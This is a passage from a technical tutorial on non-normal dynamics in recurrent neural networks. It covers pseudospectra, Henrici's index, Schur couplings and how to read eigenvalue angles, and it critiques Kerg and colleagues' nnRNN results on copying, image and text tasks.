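The delay line with w = 1 is completely non-normal but amplifies nothing. The last two rows have the same eigenvalues (all zero), the same 50 couplings and the same largest singular value. They also have the same m(k), because all their links are at distance one and m(k) does not depend on whether one link leads into the next. Only the higher powers of W distinguish them.

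Pseudospectra describe growth by how far small changes to the weights can move the eigenvalues. Ghosh gives two equivalent definitions. The ε-pseudospectrum of W is the set of complex numbers z that are eigenvalues of W + E for some E with ‖E‖ below ε, or equivalently the set of z for which ‖(zI − W)^(−1)‖ exceeds 1/ε. For a normal matrix, this set consists of disks of radius ε around the eigenvalues, but for a non-normal matrix it can extend much further. In the matrix with eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.8, adding a connection of 0.02 from the first unit to the second raises an eigenvalue to 1. A normal matrix with the same eigenvalues would need a change of 0.1.

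The Kreiss constant measures how far the pseudospectrum extends outside the unit circle relative to ε:

```
K(W) = sup over |z| > 1 of (|z| − 1) · ‖(zI − W)^(−1)‖

K(W)  ≤  peak of ‖W^k‖  ≤  e · N · K(W)
```

If a change of size 0.001 can move an eigenvalue out to 1.01, K is at least 10, and some state must grow at least tenfold. For the matrix with eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.8, K is 1.87, so the peak must lie between 1.87 and 10.2. (Ghosh prints the upper bound without the factor e, but then it fails for delay lines. A single link of weight 100 between two units gives a peak of 100, while K is about 25 and N·K only 50.)

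For a network of a few hundred units, a computer can calculate the powers of W directly, so there is little need for bounds on them. Pseudospectra are more useful for judging whether rounding or a little further training could have put an eigenvalue near the unit circle.

### Equal non-normality, unequal amplification

Reactivity is the continuous-time counterpart of the largest singular value. It is the fastest rate at which any small disturbance can start to grow, and it equals the largest eigenvalue of (J + J^T)/2, where J is the Jacobian with the leak included. In *Non-normal Dynamics on Non-reciprocal Networks*, Poggialini, Di Santo and colleagues (2025) calculated reactivity for model circuits in which each node has an excitatory and an inhibitory population. They measured non-normality as the difference between excitatory and inhibitory strength divided by the sum of the two. When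 this ratio is near zero, the main eigenvectors are almost parallel. Reactivity depends on the difference and the sum separately, so circuits with the same ratio can have many different levels of reactivity.

Henrici's normalised index, d/‖W‖_F, also doesn't determine whether a network amplifies. Murphy and Miller's two-population network has weights of 4 and −4.4 and an index of 0.999. Dividing all the weights by ten leaves the eigenvectors and the index unchanged. But with a leak of 1, the reactivity falls from 3.0 to −0.6, so the original network amplifies and the scaled one never does. This agrees with Bondanelli and Ostojic (2018), who found in *Coding with transient trajectories in recurrent neural networks* that such a network amplifies only if its excitatory weight is above roughly 1.

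Poggialini and colleagues also connected three nodes in a ring or a chain. The ring behaved like separate nodes with stronger excitation, and once they corrected for this, it was no more reactive than separate nodes. The chain was more reactive even when they held the ratio inside each node fixed. This is weaker evidence that arrangement matters at equal non-normality, because the links between nodes add non-normality, and Poggialini and colleagues had no single measure that combined the non-normality within nodes and between them.

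In *DAGGER*, Ferguson (2026) took a random network of 200 units and reassigned its connection strengths so that the strongest connections ran in one direction, without changing which units were connected or the sign of any connection. Ferguson then scaled all the strengths by the same factor so that the new network's slowest decay rate matched the original's. Peak amplification rose from 1.7 to 3.7. When Ferguson also made the strong connections stronger and the weak ones weaker, peak amplification reached 88.

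### What untrained matrices look like

These measures are hard to interpret without a baseline, because random matrices are already non-normal. Suppose the entries of W are independent Gaussians with variance g²/N. There are N² entries, so ‖W‖_F² is about N·g². The eigenvalues of a large W spread evenly over a disk of radius g, according to the circular law (*The Eigenvalues of Random Matrices*, 2021). The average of |λ|² over that disk is g²/2, so the eigenvalues account for N·g²/2, half of the total. The other half is non-normal, so d/‖W‖_F is √½, or about 0.71, for any g.

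The baseline rises if each unit can only excite or only inhibit. In the random networks of Hennequin and colleagues, half the units are excitatory and each connection exists with probability p. Their formulas imply a non-normal share of (1 + p)/2.

| Starting matrix | d/‖W‖_F |
|---|---|
| Identity, orthogonal or symmetric | 0 |
| Independent Gaussian entries | 0.71 |
| Excitatory and inhibitory units, p = 0.1 | 0.74 |
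| Excitatory and inhibitory units, p = 0.5 | 0.87 |
| Delay line | 1 |

A trained network with an index of 0.7 may have gained no non-normality from training if it started from Gaussian weights. If it started from an orthogonal matrix, all of its non-normality came from training, as in the networks that Orhan and Pitkow successfully trained from orthogonal matrices. An index of 0.7 also doesn't show that a network is disordered, since the 100-unit delay line with a return connection of 10^(−16) has an index of 0.72, almost the same as a random matrix.

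The coupling profile of a Gaussian matrix is flat. *A geometrical triumvirate of real random matrices* (2012) shows that the probability formula for its real Schur form separates into a part for the couplings and a part for the eigenvalues. The couplings are therefore independent and Gaussian, with the same variance as the original entries. Their mean size is 0.8·g/√N at every distance, or 0.08 for 100 units and g = 1. Other random networks need not have a uniform T. When Hennequin and colleagues made 80% of the units excitatory and sorted the modes by decreasing eigenvalue modulus, the couplings into modes further downstream were larger.

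Random matrices can also amplify. Bondanelli and Ostojic show that in continuous time with a leak of 1, a Gaussian network is non-normal for every g but amplifies only if g is between 0.71 and 1, above which it is unstable. The lower limit is 0.5 in discrete time, because the largest singular value of a large Gaussian matrix is about 2g.

This growth occurs only from certain starting states. A state in a random direction shrinks to about g times its length in one step. *Transient amplification in balanced neural networks* (2020) reports that, in continuous time, only 9% of eigendirections lead to amplification and the average trajectory does not grow. The peak of ‖W^k‖ is therefore an upper limit that a trained network may never approach. Calculating ‖W^k u‖ for each column u of the input matrix U shows how much of this growth the network's inputs can produce.

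### Separating the effects of B and T

Hennequin and colleagues asked how much of the amplification in random excitatory-inhibitory networks comes from T. They fed independent noise into every neuron of a linear network and defined amplification as the relative increase in the neurons' average variance compared with unconnected neurons. Eigenvalues with real parts close to 1 raise the variance by making activity decay slowly, so noise accumulates. To remove this effect, they set all the eigenvalues to zero and kept only T. The resulting network is purely feedforward, and each mode adds its own noise to the input it receives from upstream modes.

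Most couplings in the triangular part, T, had variance R²/N, where R is the radius of the disk of eigenvalues. Hennequin and colleagues derived the expected amplification from this variance, and simulations matched the formula. Amplification from T alone was weak unless R was large. If no mode decayed more than twice as slowly as a single neuron, T raised the average variance by at most 10%. With 80% excitatory units, the effect almost doubled but remained small.

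Strong amplification without slow decay therefore requires structured connectivity. Hennequin and colleagues increased this amplification by making all connections between excitatory and inhibitory neurons reciprocal and all connections within each type one-way. This lowered the largest real part of the eigenvalues without reducing the weights.

The same calculation works for a trained network in discrete time, but the contributions of B and T do not add up to the whole. With noise of variance 1 in each unit, the matrix with eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.8 gives these average variances:

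| Matrix in use | Average variance |
|---|---|
| No connections | 1 |
| T alone | 1.5 |
| B alone | 4.0 |
| B and T together | 48.9 |

Noise accumulates in one slow mode, and the coupling passes it to the other slow mode, where it accumulates again. T alone accounts for an increase of only 0.5, but removing T from the full network would eliminate over 90% of the variance. Setting the eigenvalues to zero answers Hennequin and colleagues' question about fast amplification, but it underestimates T's importance in a network with slow modes.

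### Choosing a comparison

The most informative baseline is the network's own initial matrix, saved before training. Comparing d/‖W‖_F, the block profile and the peak of ‖W^k‖ between the initial and trained matrices shows how training changed them. If nobody saved the initial matrix, new draws from the same initialisation are the next best baseline.

Comparing the trained matrix W with random matrices made by shuffling its entries tests whether the placement of the weights matters, because shuffling keeps their distribution. If each unit is purely excitatory or inhibitory, the entries should be shuffled only within each column, so that every unit keeps its sign.

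A stricter test keeps B and shuffles the coupling blocks of T among positions of the same shape. Every shuffled matrix has the same eigenvalues and Henrici index as the trained one, so any difference in the profile or the peak must come from the arrangement of the couplings. In the chain of 50 links, most shuffles would break the chain into short pieces and lower the peak from 10^15 by many orders of magnitude. With the 50 separate pairs, a shuffle would tend to join some links and raise the peak above 2.

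## Reading the eigenvalue angles

An eigenvalue's angle is evidence about memory only together with its modulus, the network's initialization and the size of T. Eigenvalues spaced evenly around a circle suggest that a network stores information by rotation, but a delay line with one tiny extra connection also has such a spectrum, and random matrices have roughly uniform angles before any training.

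### From angle to period

A rotation by θ per step completes a full turn in 2π/θ steps, or 360/θ with θ in degrees. At 45° the period is eight steps. At 100° the period is 3.6 steps, but the state first returns to its original direction after 18 steps, which is five full turns. The two eigenvalues of a pair have angles θ and −θ, so the angle between 0° and 180° is enough to describe both. No rotation can have a period below two steps, because turning by 270° per step is the same as turning by 90° the other way.

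The modulus r limits how long the rotation lasts. After one full turn, the state has shrunk to r^(2π/θ) of its size:

| Modulus | θ = 180° (2 steps) | θ = 45° (8 steps) | θ = 3.6° (100 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.004 | 8·10^(−31) |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.43 | 0.00003 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.37 |
| 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

Slow rotations need moduli much closer to 1 than fast ones to retain the same fraction of their content over one full turn. To retain half, a rotation of 45° per step needs a modulus of 0.917, and a rotation of 3.6° per step needs 0.993.

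In a linear network without input, every rotation eventually dies out if all the eigenvalue moduli are below 1. *Linear Recurrent Neural Networks as Time-Delay Embeddings* (Ng and Kutz, 2026) suggests that trained linear networks tend to have such eigenvalues because the mapping between the input and state series then stays well-conditioned, however long the series. But the paper's bounds concern the largest singular value of W, which can exceed the largest modulus when W is non-normal.

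Angles of small eigenvalues deserve little weight because their rotations fade before completing a turn and because the angles are unreliable. An error of size e in an eigenvalue of modulus r can change its angle by as much as arcsin(e/r). If e is 0.01, that is 0.6° for a modulus of 1 and 30° for a modulus of 0.02, and an eigenvalue of modulus 0.01 or less could have any angle. A program usually returns the exact zero eigenvalues of an LSTM's Jacobian as tiny numbers with arbitrary angles, and a plain histogram counts each of them as much as an eigenvalue on the unit circle.

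### Discrete and continuous time

In a continuous-time model, the angle of an eigenvalue in the complex plane is not the rotation per step. Write λ = a + ib, and let each unit leak at rate 1. The factors by which a mode changes over time t are

```
discrete time:      λ^t          = r^t · e^(iθt)
continuous time:    e^((λ−1)t)   = e^((a−1)t) · e^(ibt)
```

In continuous time, the imaginary part b is the speed of rotation, in radians per time constant, and the real part a determines growth or decay. The limit of stability is the vertical line a = 1 instead of the unit circle. For example, if λ = 0.9i, the state in discrete time makes a full turn in four steps and keeps 66% of its size. In continuous time, a full turn takes seven time constants, and the state shrinks to 0.1% of its original size.

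Jarne derives the continuous-time expression but simulates the networks with a step equal to the time constant, so the discrete-time expression applies to them. The printed formula for the oscillation frequency, b/(2πa), uses the tangent of the eigenvalue's angle instead of the angle itself. The tangent and the angle are nearly equal for slow oscillations, but at 60° the formula gives a frequency 65% too high.

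The logarithm of a discrete-time eigenvalue, ln r + iθ, gives its continuous-time rate. Torre and colleagues instead applied a Möbius transformation to the eigenvalues of their Jacobians, then measured the fraction that were unstable and the fraction that were complex. Both fractions rose sharply during training, when the fixed point lost its stability and oscillations began. The usual Möbius transformation for this, (λ−1)/(λ+1), maps the unit circle to the imaginary axis. This is enough for counting, but it distorts frequencies, because an eigenvalue on the unit circle at angle θ maps to i·tan(θ/2) rather than iθ.

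An eigenvalue's angle or imaginary part can also reflect a rhythm that came from the network's input. Jamkhandi, Korojy and colleagues (2026), in *JEDI*, drove a network with sine waves of 1 to 10 Hz and fitted new recurrent weights to its activity. At higher frequencies, the fitted eigenvalues spread further along the imaginary axis, while their real parts hardly changed. But the frequency varied only in the original network's input. The fitted networks received no sine wave and had to produce the rhythm with their own weights, so their spectra correctly describe the activity but not the connections that originally produced it.

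### The spectrum of a ring

A ring of N units passes the content of each unit to the next and the content of the last unit to the first, all with weight 1. Call its matrix S and suppose that Sv = λv. Entry j+1 of Sv is entry j of v, so

```
v(j+1) = v(j) / λ
```

Each link divides the entry by λ. After N links the chain returns to the first unit, so λ^N must equal 1. The N solutions all have modulus 1, and their angles are 0, 360°/N, 2·360°/N and so on.

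S only moves numbers between units, so it never changes the length of a state. It is therefore orthogonal and normal, so T = 0 and every 2×2 block is a pure rotation. The Schur modes are waves around the ring. For each whole number k there is a cosine wave and a sine wave with k crests. Moving a wave by one unit shifts its phase by k·360°/N, which is a rotation in the plane of the two waves. A pulse in one unit is a sum of all the waves with their crests aligned at that unit. One step later, the waves' phases have shifted by different angles, and their crests align at the next unit.

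In *Traveling Waves Encode the Recent Past and Enhance Sequence Learning* (2023), activity moves across the units of a trained network at about one unit per step. A plot of this activity by spatial and temporal frequency has a strong band along the diagonal, which matches the ring's relation between the number of crests and the speed of rotation. Some of the networks started with random recurrent weights and no such waves, then developed them in training. The waves need not be visible across individual units, because any normal matrix with the ring's eigenvalues moves activity around a ring of perpendicular patterns, each of which may involve every unit.

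The same ring stores almost nothing in continuous time with a leak of 1. The real parts of its eigenvalues are cos(k·360°/N), which equals 1 only for k = 0. A pulse spreads out as it travels until all units are equally active. In the continuous-time networks of *ORGaNICs* (2018), one chain-shaped recurrent matrix has only two eigenvalues with real part 1. Only the oscillations from those two eigenvalues persist, and their imaginary parts set the frequencies.

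### Several predictions for one task

Suppose a network has to hold eight symbols, each consisting of eight numbers. It could have eight slots of eight units and move the content of every slot to the next slot at each step. The first units of the slots then form a ring of eight, as do the second units, and so on. The network is eight separate rings, so its 64 eigenvalues lie on multiples of 45°, eight on each. Other mechanisms predict other angles:

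| Mechanism | Predicted angles |
|---|---|
| One ring of 64 units | Multiples of 5.6°, one eigenvalue on each |
| Eight slots of eight units | Multiples of 45°, eight eigenvalues on each |
| Copying by rotation, due after 20 steps | Randomly chosen multiples of 18° |
| Holding a constant value | 0° |
| Delay line | None, since all eigenvalues are zero |

The first two rows look the same in a histogram with eight 45° bins, because each has eight eigenvalues in every bin. "Uniform" is therefore too vague to test. The prediction has to specify the spacing and the number of eigenvalues at each angle.

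Karuvally, Delmastro and Siegelmann (2023), in *Episodic Memory Theory for the Mechanistic Interpretation of Recurrent Neural Networks*, predicted the eigenvalue angles of tanh networks trained to repeat a list over and over, deriving the slot mechanism as the expected solution. For eight vectors of eight numbers, the angles in networks of 128 units differed from the predictions by an average of 0.0005 radians. In a network trained to repeat 16 vectors of five numbers, the eigenvalues formed 16 evenly spaced clusters, but each cluster contained only three or four eigenvalues instead of the expected five. Karuvally and colleagues conclude that this network had used its nonlinearity to compress 80 bits into 63 dimensions.

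They compare only the angles, not the moduli, on the grounds that tanh keeps activity bounded when moduli exceed 1. This is reasonable for their networks, which had to keep replaying the list and so could not have been delay lines. Counting the large moduli is not enough by itself either. Dräger trained a 72-unit network on a list of the same size and found 64 modes with high moduli, as the slot mechanism predicts, but the network also needed some of its triangular couplings to replay the list accurately.

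### A delay line that looks like a ring

The 100-unit delay line with a tiny return connection, which earlier showed the effect of rounding errors, also shows how misleading angles can be. With links of weight 1 and a return link of any strength ε, its eigenvalues satisfy

```
λ^100 = ε
```

With ε = 10^(−10), every eigenvalue has modulus 0.794 and the angles are exactly 3.6° apart, as in a perfect ring. But the network is in practice a delay line, because a pulse travels down the chain at full size and returns to the start at one ten-billionth of that size.

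Henrici's index reveals what the angles hide. The squared entries of W sum to 99 + ε², and the eigenvalues account for 100·ε^(1/50), so

```
d² = 99 + ε² − 100·ε^(1/50)
```

| Return link ε | Modulus | Angles | d | Pulse after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none | 9.9 | 0 |
| 10^(−16) | 0.69 | every 3.6° | 7.2 | 10^(−16) |
| 10^(−10) | 0.794 | every 3.6° | 6.0 | 10^(−10) |
| 0.01 | 0.955 | every 3.6° | 2.8 | 0.01 |
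| 1 | 1 | every 3.6° | 0 | 1 |

A pulse can keep its size even though every eigenvalue has magnitude below 1, because the eigenvectors are far from perpendicular. Each link divides an eigenvector's entries by λ, so they grow in magnitude by 26% from one unit to the next, and the last entry is eight billion times as large as the first. If the first entry of every eigenvector is 1, a pulse in the first unit is the average of all hundred eigenvectors, because their entries cancel at every other unit. After one step, each eigenvector's contribution has shrunk by 21%, but the entries now cancel everywhere except at the second unit, where they are 26% larger than at the first, so the pulse keeps its size.

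Random noise can supply the return link. In *Perturbations of Jordan Matrices*, Davies and Hager added noise of size 10^(−10) to every entry of a 100-unit chain, and most of the eigenvalues moved close to a circle. They prove that, in a chain of N units, a change of norm δ can produce an eigenvalue anywhere within δ^(1/N) of zero, but none beyond (δN)^(1/N). For δ = 10^(−10) and N = 100, these radii are 0.794 and 0.83. Extra connections in the direction of flow leave the eigenvalues at zero, so the circle comes from connections that lead backwards. In *Matrix Perturbation Theory in the Tangent Space of Isospectral Matrices* (2026), even a change of norm 0.001 tangent to the set of matrices with the same eigenvalues moved those of a 100-unit chain to a circle of radius 0.87.

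The eigenvalues of short chains are less misleading. With a return link of 10^(−10), the eigenvalues of a ten-unit chain have modulus 0.1, and those of a five-unit chain 0.01. *Quantitative results for banded Toeplitz matrices subject to random and deterministic perturbations* (2021) describes how, when every entry is changed, the eigenvalues likewise stay close to zero in small matrices and quickly approach the ring's positions as the matrix grows. *Convergence of the spectral measure of non normal matrices* (2011) proves that the eigenvalues of ever longer chains become uniform on the unit circle itself when the chains have Gaussian noise that shrinks as a power of N. *Universality of the ESD for a fixed matrix plus small random noise* (2014) extends this result beyond Gaussian noise and shows that nearly all eigenvalues stay near zero if the matrix consists of sufficiently short chains.

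So in a large network, the modulus may give no warning either. A chain of 1,000 units with a return link of 10^(−10) has eigenvalues of modulus 0.977. Its d is 6.6, but its normalised index d/‖W‖_F is only 0.21, compared with 0.60 for a chain of 100 units and 0.07 for one of 10,000.

A more direct check is the trace of W^k, the sum of its diagonal entries. The i-th diagonal entry shows how much of a pulse in unit i is back in unit i after k steps. The trace is also the sum of the kth powers of the eigenvalues, so

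```
tr(W^k)/N = average of r^k · cos(kθ) over all eigenvalues
```

This average depends on both the angles and the moduli of the eigenvalues, and computing it from powers of W avoids having to compute the sensitive eigenvalues themselves. At k = N, it is 1 for a ring and 10^(−10) for the chain with the weak return link, regardless of their length. For the network with eight slots of eight units, it is 1 at k = 8 and zero at every smaller k.

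### Angles that training did not produce

A random Gaussian matrix has its eigenvalues spread over a disk, so their angles are roughly uniform. This is not peculiar to Gaussian entries. *The single ring theorem* (2009) covers matrices with any reasonable set of singular values between two independent random rotations, and their eigenvalues too are spread symmetrically around zero. Five matrices of 100 units show how little an angle histogram can distinguish:

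| Matrix | Angles | Moduli | d/‖W‖_F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | Evenly spaced | 1 | 0 |
| Random orthogonal | Roughly uniform | 1 | 0 |
| Chain, return link 10^(−10) | Evenly spaced | 0.794 | 0.60 |
| Random Gaussian, g = 1 | Roughly uniform | 0 to about 1 | 0.71 |
| Delay line | None | 0 | 1 |

Training may leave the starting angles almost unchanged. Kerg and colleagues drew the initial angles of their rotation blocks uniformly from the whole circle, so roughly uniform angles after training would not show that the task produced them. Eigenvalues can also be hard to train. In *Memory Determines Learning Direction* (2025), state-space models initialized with poorly chosen eigenvalues had shorter memories after training than models with well-chosen eigenvalues had before training. On three tasks, models with fixed eigenvalues did at least as well as models with trainable ones. Rickenbach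 and colleagues found that how much the eigenvalues change during training depends on the architecture. S4 began with most moduli between 0.5 and 1 and ended with a sharp peak near 1, while linear attention largely kept the shape of its initial distribution.

Training settings can determine the angles even when the task does not. Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the identity*, trained two consecutive linear layers to reproduce their input. One layer can rotate the input if the other rotates it back, so many pairs of matrices solve the task equally well. The first layer's eigenvalues spread along an arc near the unit circle without weight decay, a penalty on large weights, but gathered near 1, where the angle is zero, with it. With only one number per layer, both weights ended at 1 or both at −1, depending on where they started. A recurrent network has less freedom because it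 applies the same matrix at every step, but the task still doesn't constrain rotations that don't affect the network's readout.

Clustered angles are better evidence of learning than uniform ones. The networks of Karuvally and colleagues started from random weights, whose eigenvalues do not cluster at multiples of 45°. Small shifts in the angles can also matter. The copying solution of Henaff and colleagues with a total delay of 20 steps uses angles at multiples of 18°, and every angle in a random orthogonal matrix is already within 9° of one. Training could move every eigenvalue to its nearest multiple and barely change a coarse histogram, but in a typical 100-unit network tr(W^20)/N would rise from about 0.05 or less to 1.

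### From angles to a reading

1. List the modulus, angle and period of every block, with one angle per complex pair. Weight each angle by r^D, where D is the number of steps for which the task requires memory. With D = 20, an eigenvalue of modulus 0.99 gets a weight of 0.82 and one of modulus 0.8 gets 0.01.

2. Plot the eigenvalues in the complex plane before and after training, on the same axes. Saved checkpoints make it possible to follow individual eigenvalues, which is otherwise guesswork if they have moved further than the distance between neighbours.

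3. Write down the angles that each candidate mechanism predicts, and how many eigenvalues belong at each, before looking at the trained network. Then compute tr(W^k)/N for every k up to the longest predicted period.

4. Compare the result with the initial distribution instead of a perfectly uniform one. A real Gaussian matrix of 100 units has about eight real eigenvalues, all at 0° or 180°, so a strict test of uniformity could reject a network that nobody has trained. Standard tests also assume independent angles, whereas the eigenvalues of random matrices tend to keep their distance from each other. Drawing a thousand matrices from the network's initialisation and computing the same statistics for each avoids both problems.

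5. Read the angles together with d and T. Moduli near 1, a small d and a trace that returns to 1 at the predicted step support rotation. If the weights in step 1 dismiss nearly every eigenvalue but T is large, the network may still hold information for a long time. In the chain with the weak return link, r^50 is only 10^(−5), yet after 50 steps the pulse is intact. Following a pulse from the input matrix U through the powers of W would show it.

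## A published reading: networks trained on copying, images and text

Kerg and colleagues designed a recurrent network whose weights are already in Schur form, trained it on three tasks and compared the resulting moduli, angles and couplings. The network that learned to copy a list ended with T nearly zero and with angles all around the circle. The network that learned to predict text ended with a structured T and with angles clustered together, and the one that classified images fell in between. They concluded that tasks that only require storage lead to rotations, while tasks that require continuous computation on new inputs lead to the transient dynamics of T. The text result supports this conclusion better than the copying result does, because the copying network ended close to its initialization.

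### How the nnRNN builds its weights

The design was first meant to fix a problem in training. To calculate how the error depends on earlier states, the training program multiplies a gradient by the transposed Jacobian once for each step back in time. Over hundreds of steps, the gradient tends to vanish or explode. An orthogonal W preserves the length of every vector, so it prevents both problems wherever φ has slope 1, but it also cannot amplify a signal or let it fade.

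Kerg and colleagues kept the eigenvalue moduli near 1 but dropped the requirement that the eigenvectors be perpendicular. Their non-normal RNN, or nnRNN, assembles Q(B + T)Q^T from trainable parts, and each block of B is a rotation block with modulus γ and angle θ:

```
B_i = γ_i · [ cos θ_i   −sin θ_i ]
            [ sin θ_i    cos θ_i ]
```

Each part has its own rules in training:

- Q stays exactly orthogonal, thanks to an optimiser taken from expRNN, an earlier network whose entire recurrent matrix is orthogonal.
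- The angles θ start at random values, uniform around the circle, and can change freely.
- The moduli γ start at 1, and a penalty of δ times the sum of (1 − γ_i)² discourages them from moving away.
- The entries of T can also change freely, apart from a mild penalty on their squares. Since the network starts out orthogonal, T starts at zero.

An analyst can therefore read B and T from the parameters without running the QR algorithm. Assembling W still takes on the order of N³ operations at each update. The blocks stay in the order the program created them, and reordering them would change T unless T is zero.

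The nonlinearity is modReLU, which adds a trainable offset to the size of each unit's input, outputs zero if the result is negative, and otherwise keeps the input's sign. The offsets start at zero, where modReLU changes nothing, so the network is initially linear. Once the offsets have changed, units that output zero alter the Jacobian as they do in a ReLU network. Kerg and colleagues interpreted W itself, which assumes that few units output zero at any time.

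### How fast a signal can grow

Moduli of 1 do not prevent growth if T is nonzero. A reviewer of the paper by Kerg and colleagues gave a simple example:

```
[ 1   2 ]^k      [ 1   2k ]
[ 0   1 ]     =  [ 0    1 ]
```

Both eigenvalues are 1, yet the coupling between the two modes grows by 2 at every step. Gradients pass through the same matrices, so they grow too.

Proposition 2 of Kerg and colleagues covers the case of N modes. Let A have 1 everywhere on the diagonal and the same number x everywhere above it. One can write A = I + xM, where M has ones above the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and expand the power:

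```
A^k = I + k·x·M + (k(k−1)/2)·x²·M² + …
```

M^N is zero, so the sum stops at the x^(N−1) term, and every entry of A^k is a polynomial in k of degree at most N−1. Kerg and colleagues prove this by induction on k. An eigenvalue of modulus above 1 would instead make A^k grow exponentially.

Polynomial growth can still be fast when the degree is high. The text network had 1,024 units and trained on sequences of 150 or 300 steps, so the degree could exceed the number of steps. In a chain of 1,024 modes where each mode keeps its content and also adds a tenth of it to the next, the total activity rises by exactly 10% per step until some of it reaches the end of the chain. A pulse of size 1 grows to a total of 1.6 million after 150 steps. The growth is polynomial only over times much longer than the training sequences.

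Lowering γ leaves room for couplings. The squared singular values of W add up to the sum of its squared entries, so if every γ is 1, their average is

```
1 + ‖T‖_F² / N
```

and any coupling at all pushes the largest singular value above 1. If every γ is 0.958, the average is 0.918 + ‖T‖_F²/N instead. In a network of 1,024 units, the total squared coupling can then reach 84 before the average exceeds 1. The text networks had a mean γ of about 0.958, which Kerg and colleagues interpret as a compromise between vanishing and exploding gradients. In an example that they plot, the gradients grew polynomially on their way back through time and did not explode during training.

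### Copying: little sign of change

In the copy task, the network read ten symbols from an alphabet of eight and reproduced them after a delay of 200 steps. It had 128 units, and therefore 64 rotation blocks. The nnRNN learned the task as quickly and as well as the orthogonal networks. An LSTM struggled, and an ordinary recurrent network without orthogonal initialization failed.

After training, T was almost zero, the mean γ was close to 1, and the angles were roughly uniform. Kerg and colleagues note that this matches the explicit solution of Henaff and colleagues, in which planes rotate at many different speeds and realign when it is time to output a symbol.

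They also write that the nnRNN "easily learns to eliminate non-normal dynamics" on such tasks, but the network started with T = 0, so it had none to eliminate. The angles were also uniform and every γ was 1 at the start, so all three features of the trained network could be left over from its initialisation. The result does show that copying can be learned without building up couplings.

The penalties probably don't explain this outcome. The penalty on T had a weight of 10^(−6) for copying and 10^(−4) for images and text, so T stayed smallest where the penalty was weakest. The penalty on γ was also weak for copying, where its weight δ was 0.0001. That was the lowest setting in a range that went up to 1, although Kerg and colleagues describe δ as high overall. Moving all 64 moduli to 0.95 would have added 0.000016 to the loss, compared with a loss of 0.095 for a network that guesses.

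The task itself was a much stronger reason for γ to stay near 1. The network must output each symbol 210 steps after receiving it. With γ = 0.95, the symbol's signal would shrink to 0.002% of its original size over those steps, and the gradient would shrink equally on its way back. The moduli started near 1, but they probably stayed there because copying is hard to learn otherwise.

The angles are less informative because the rotation solution requires multiples of 360°/210, or about 1.7°, and a histogram of 64 angles cannot show whether training moved each one into place. The trace of W^210 could show this, as with the shorter delay discussed earlier.

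A more demanding experiment would initialize the copying networks with a large T and directly test whether training does "eliminate" it.

### Images: between copying and text

In the image task, the network received a picture of a handwritten digit one pixel at a time and then classified the digit. The pixels came in a scrambled order, the same for every picture, so related pixels could be hundreds of steps apart. With 512 units, the nnRNN was as accurate as the orthogonal networks and more accurate than the LSTM.

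Kerg and colleagues describe the image network's trained angles as rather flat, close to those of the copying network. T was much weaker than in the text network but still present. They therefore place the three tasks on a spectrum from copying to text, with images somewhere in the middle.

The small T was learned, since T started at zero. The flat distribution of angles, as with copying, could be left over from initialization. The ranking of the tasks by the strength of T is hard to attribute to the tasks alone, because the networks had 128, 512 and 1,024 units, and larger networks had a stronger T. Learning rates and penalties also differed. Kerg and colleagues compared the matrices only in plots, without calculating a measure such as d/‖W‖_F, which would at least have corrected for the size of the weights.

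### Text: angles that moved

The text network was trained to predict each next character in the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. It must combine many recent characters to make a prediction at every step, whereas the copying network has to respond only at the end. The text network carried its hidden state over from one training sequence to the next.

The trained network had a narrow distribution of angles, a T with visible structure and a mean γ of about 0.958. A mode with that modulus loses half its content every 16 steps and retains 0.16% after 150, so the network's rotations alone would keep little from more than a few dozen characters back.

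The angles are the strongest evidence in the paper that the task shaped the weights. They started out uniformly distributed, so if nearly all of them ended close together, training must have moved them by an average of at least 45°. Neither penalty acts on the angles, and the image network's angles started from the same distribution but stayed almost uniform.

Kerg and colleagues suggest that the aligned angles promote a delay line in T, without deriving why. A calculation with two planes supports a link between alignment and useful couplings. Suppose that one plane feeds its content to another with strength 1 and without turning it, and that both have a modulus of 0.958. If the planes rotate at the same speed, every new contribution is in step with what the second plane already holds. A pulse of size 1 in the first plane then produces activity in the second of

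```
k · 0.958^(k−1)
```

after k steps, with a peak of 8.9 at step 23. If the second plane turns 90° further per step than the first, the contributions partly cancel, and its activity never exceeds 1.4. The same coupling thus has over six times as much effect at its peak when the angles match. This gives training a reason to align the angles once couplings become useful, though the published matrices do not show which came first.

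The comparison with a delay line is loose, because a mode with a modulus of 0.958 keeps most of its content from one step to the next. In a chain of such modes with matching angles, a pulse into the first mode peaks in the second at step 23 and in the third around step 47, whatever the strength of the links. Each mode therefore holds a mixture of many inputs. This mixture could help with prediction, which depends on the combination of recent characters, but it would not preserve their exact order as a delay line does.

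Kerg and colleagues also did not analyse how U feeds the Schur modes, so their reading does not establish which characters enter the chain or where.

### Entries that belong to neither part

The evidence for the chain is the coupling profile discussed earlier. Its peak at distance one includes entries from the rotation blocks. Kerg and colleagues report that the entries at this distance fall into two groups, one from the rotations and a smaller one from the couplings.

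The figure's caption attributes the rotation group to the cosine of uniformly distributed angles, but the main text says that the angles in this network strongly align, and the appendix calls their distribution very narrow. The caption is probably mistaken, particularly since the entry beside the diagonal in a rotation block is a sine. The angles affect how much of the peak comes from rotation. If they cluster near 0°, the sines are small and the blocks contribute little. If they cluster near 90°, the blocks contribute entries close to 0.958, and the peak would be there even without a chain.

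The printed formula creates a second difficulty. As noted earlier, it places a free entry t of the triangular part inside each rotation block, where it adds to the sine. This does not look like a simple misprint, because Kerg and colleagues count N(N−1)/2 numbers in T, and that total includes the entries inside the blocks. If the eigenvalues are still a complex pair, their modulus is then

```
√( γ² + γ·t·sin θ )
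```

In a block with γ = 0.958 and θ = 90°, a t of 0.086 is enough to raise the modulus to 1. The block would then lack the decay that distinguishes the text network from the copying network.

Small angles are even more sensitive. A block with γ = 0.958, θ = 2° and t = −0.05 has real eigenvalues, about 0.98 and 0.93, so it does not rotate the state. An analyst who read only its parameters would still report a rotation of 2° per step.

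This problem does not affect the copying result, because all of its triangular entries are near zero. For images and text, the published γ and θ are eigenvalue moduli and angles only if the program removes the entries inside the blocks. Anyone reusing the code that Kerg and colleagues released should check for this and for the direction of the couplings. The triangular weights are described as upper triangular in the documentation but are below the diagonal in the paper.

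### Whether T improves the predictions

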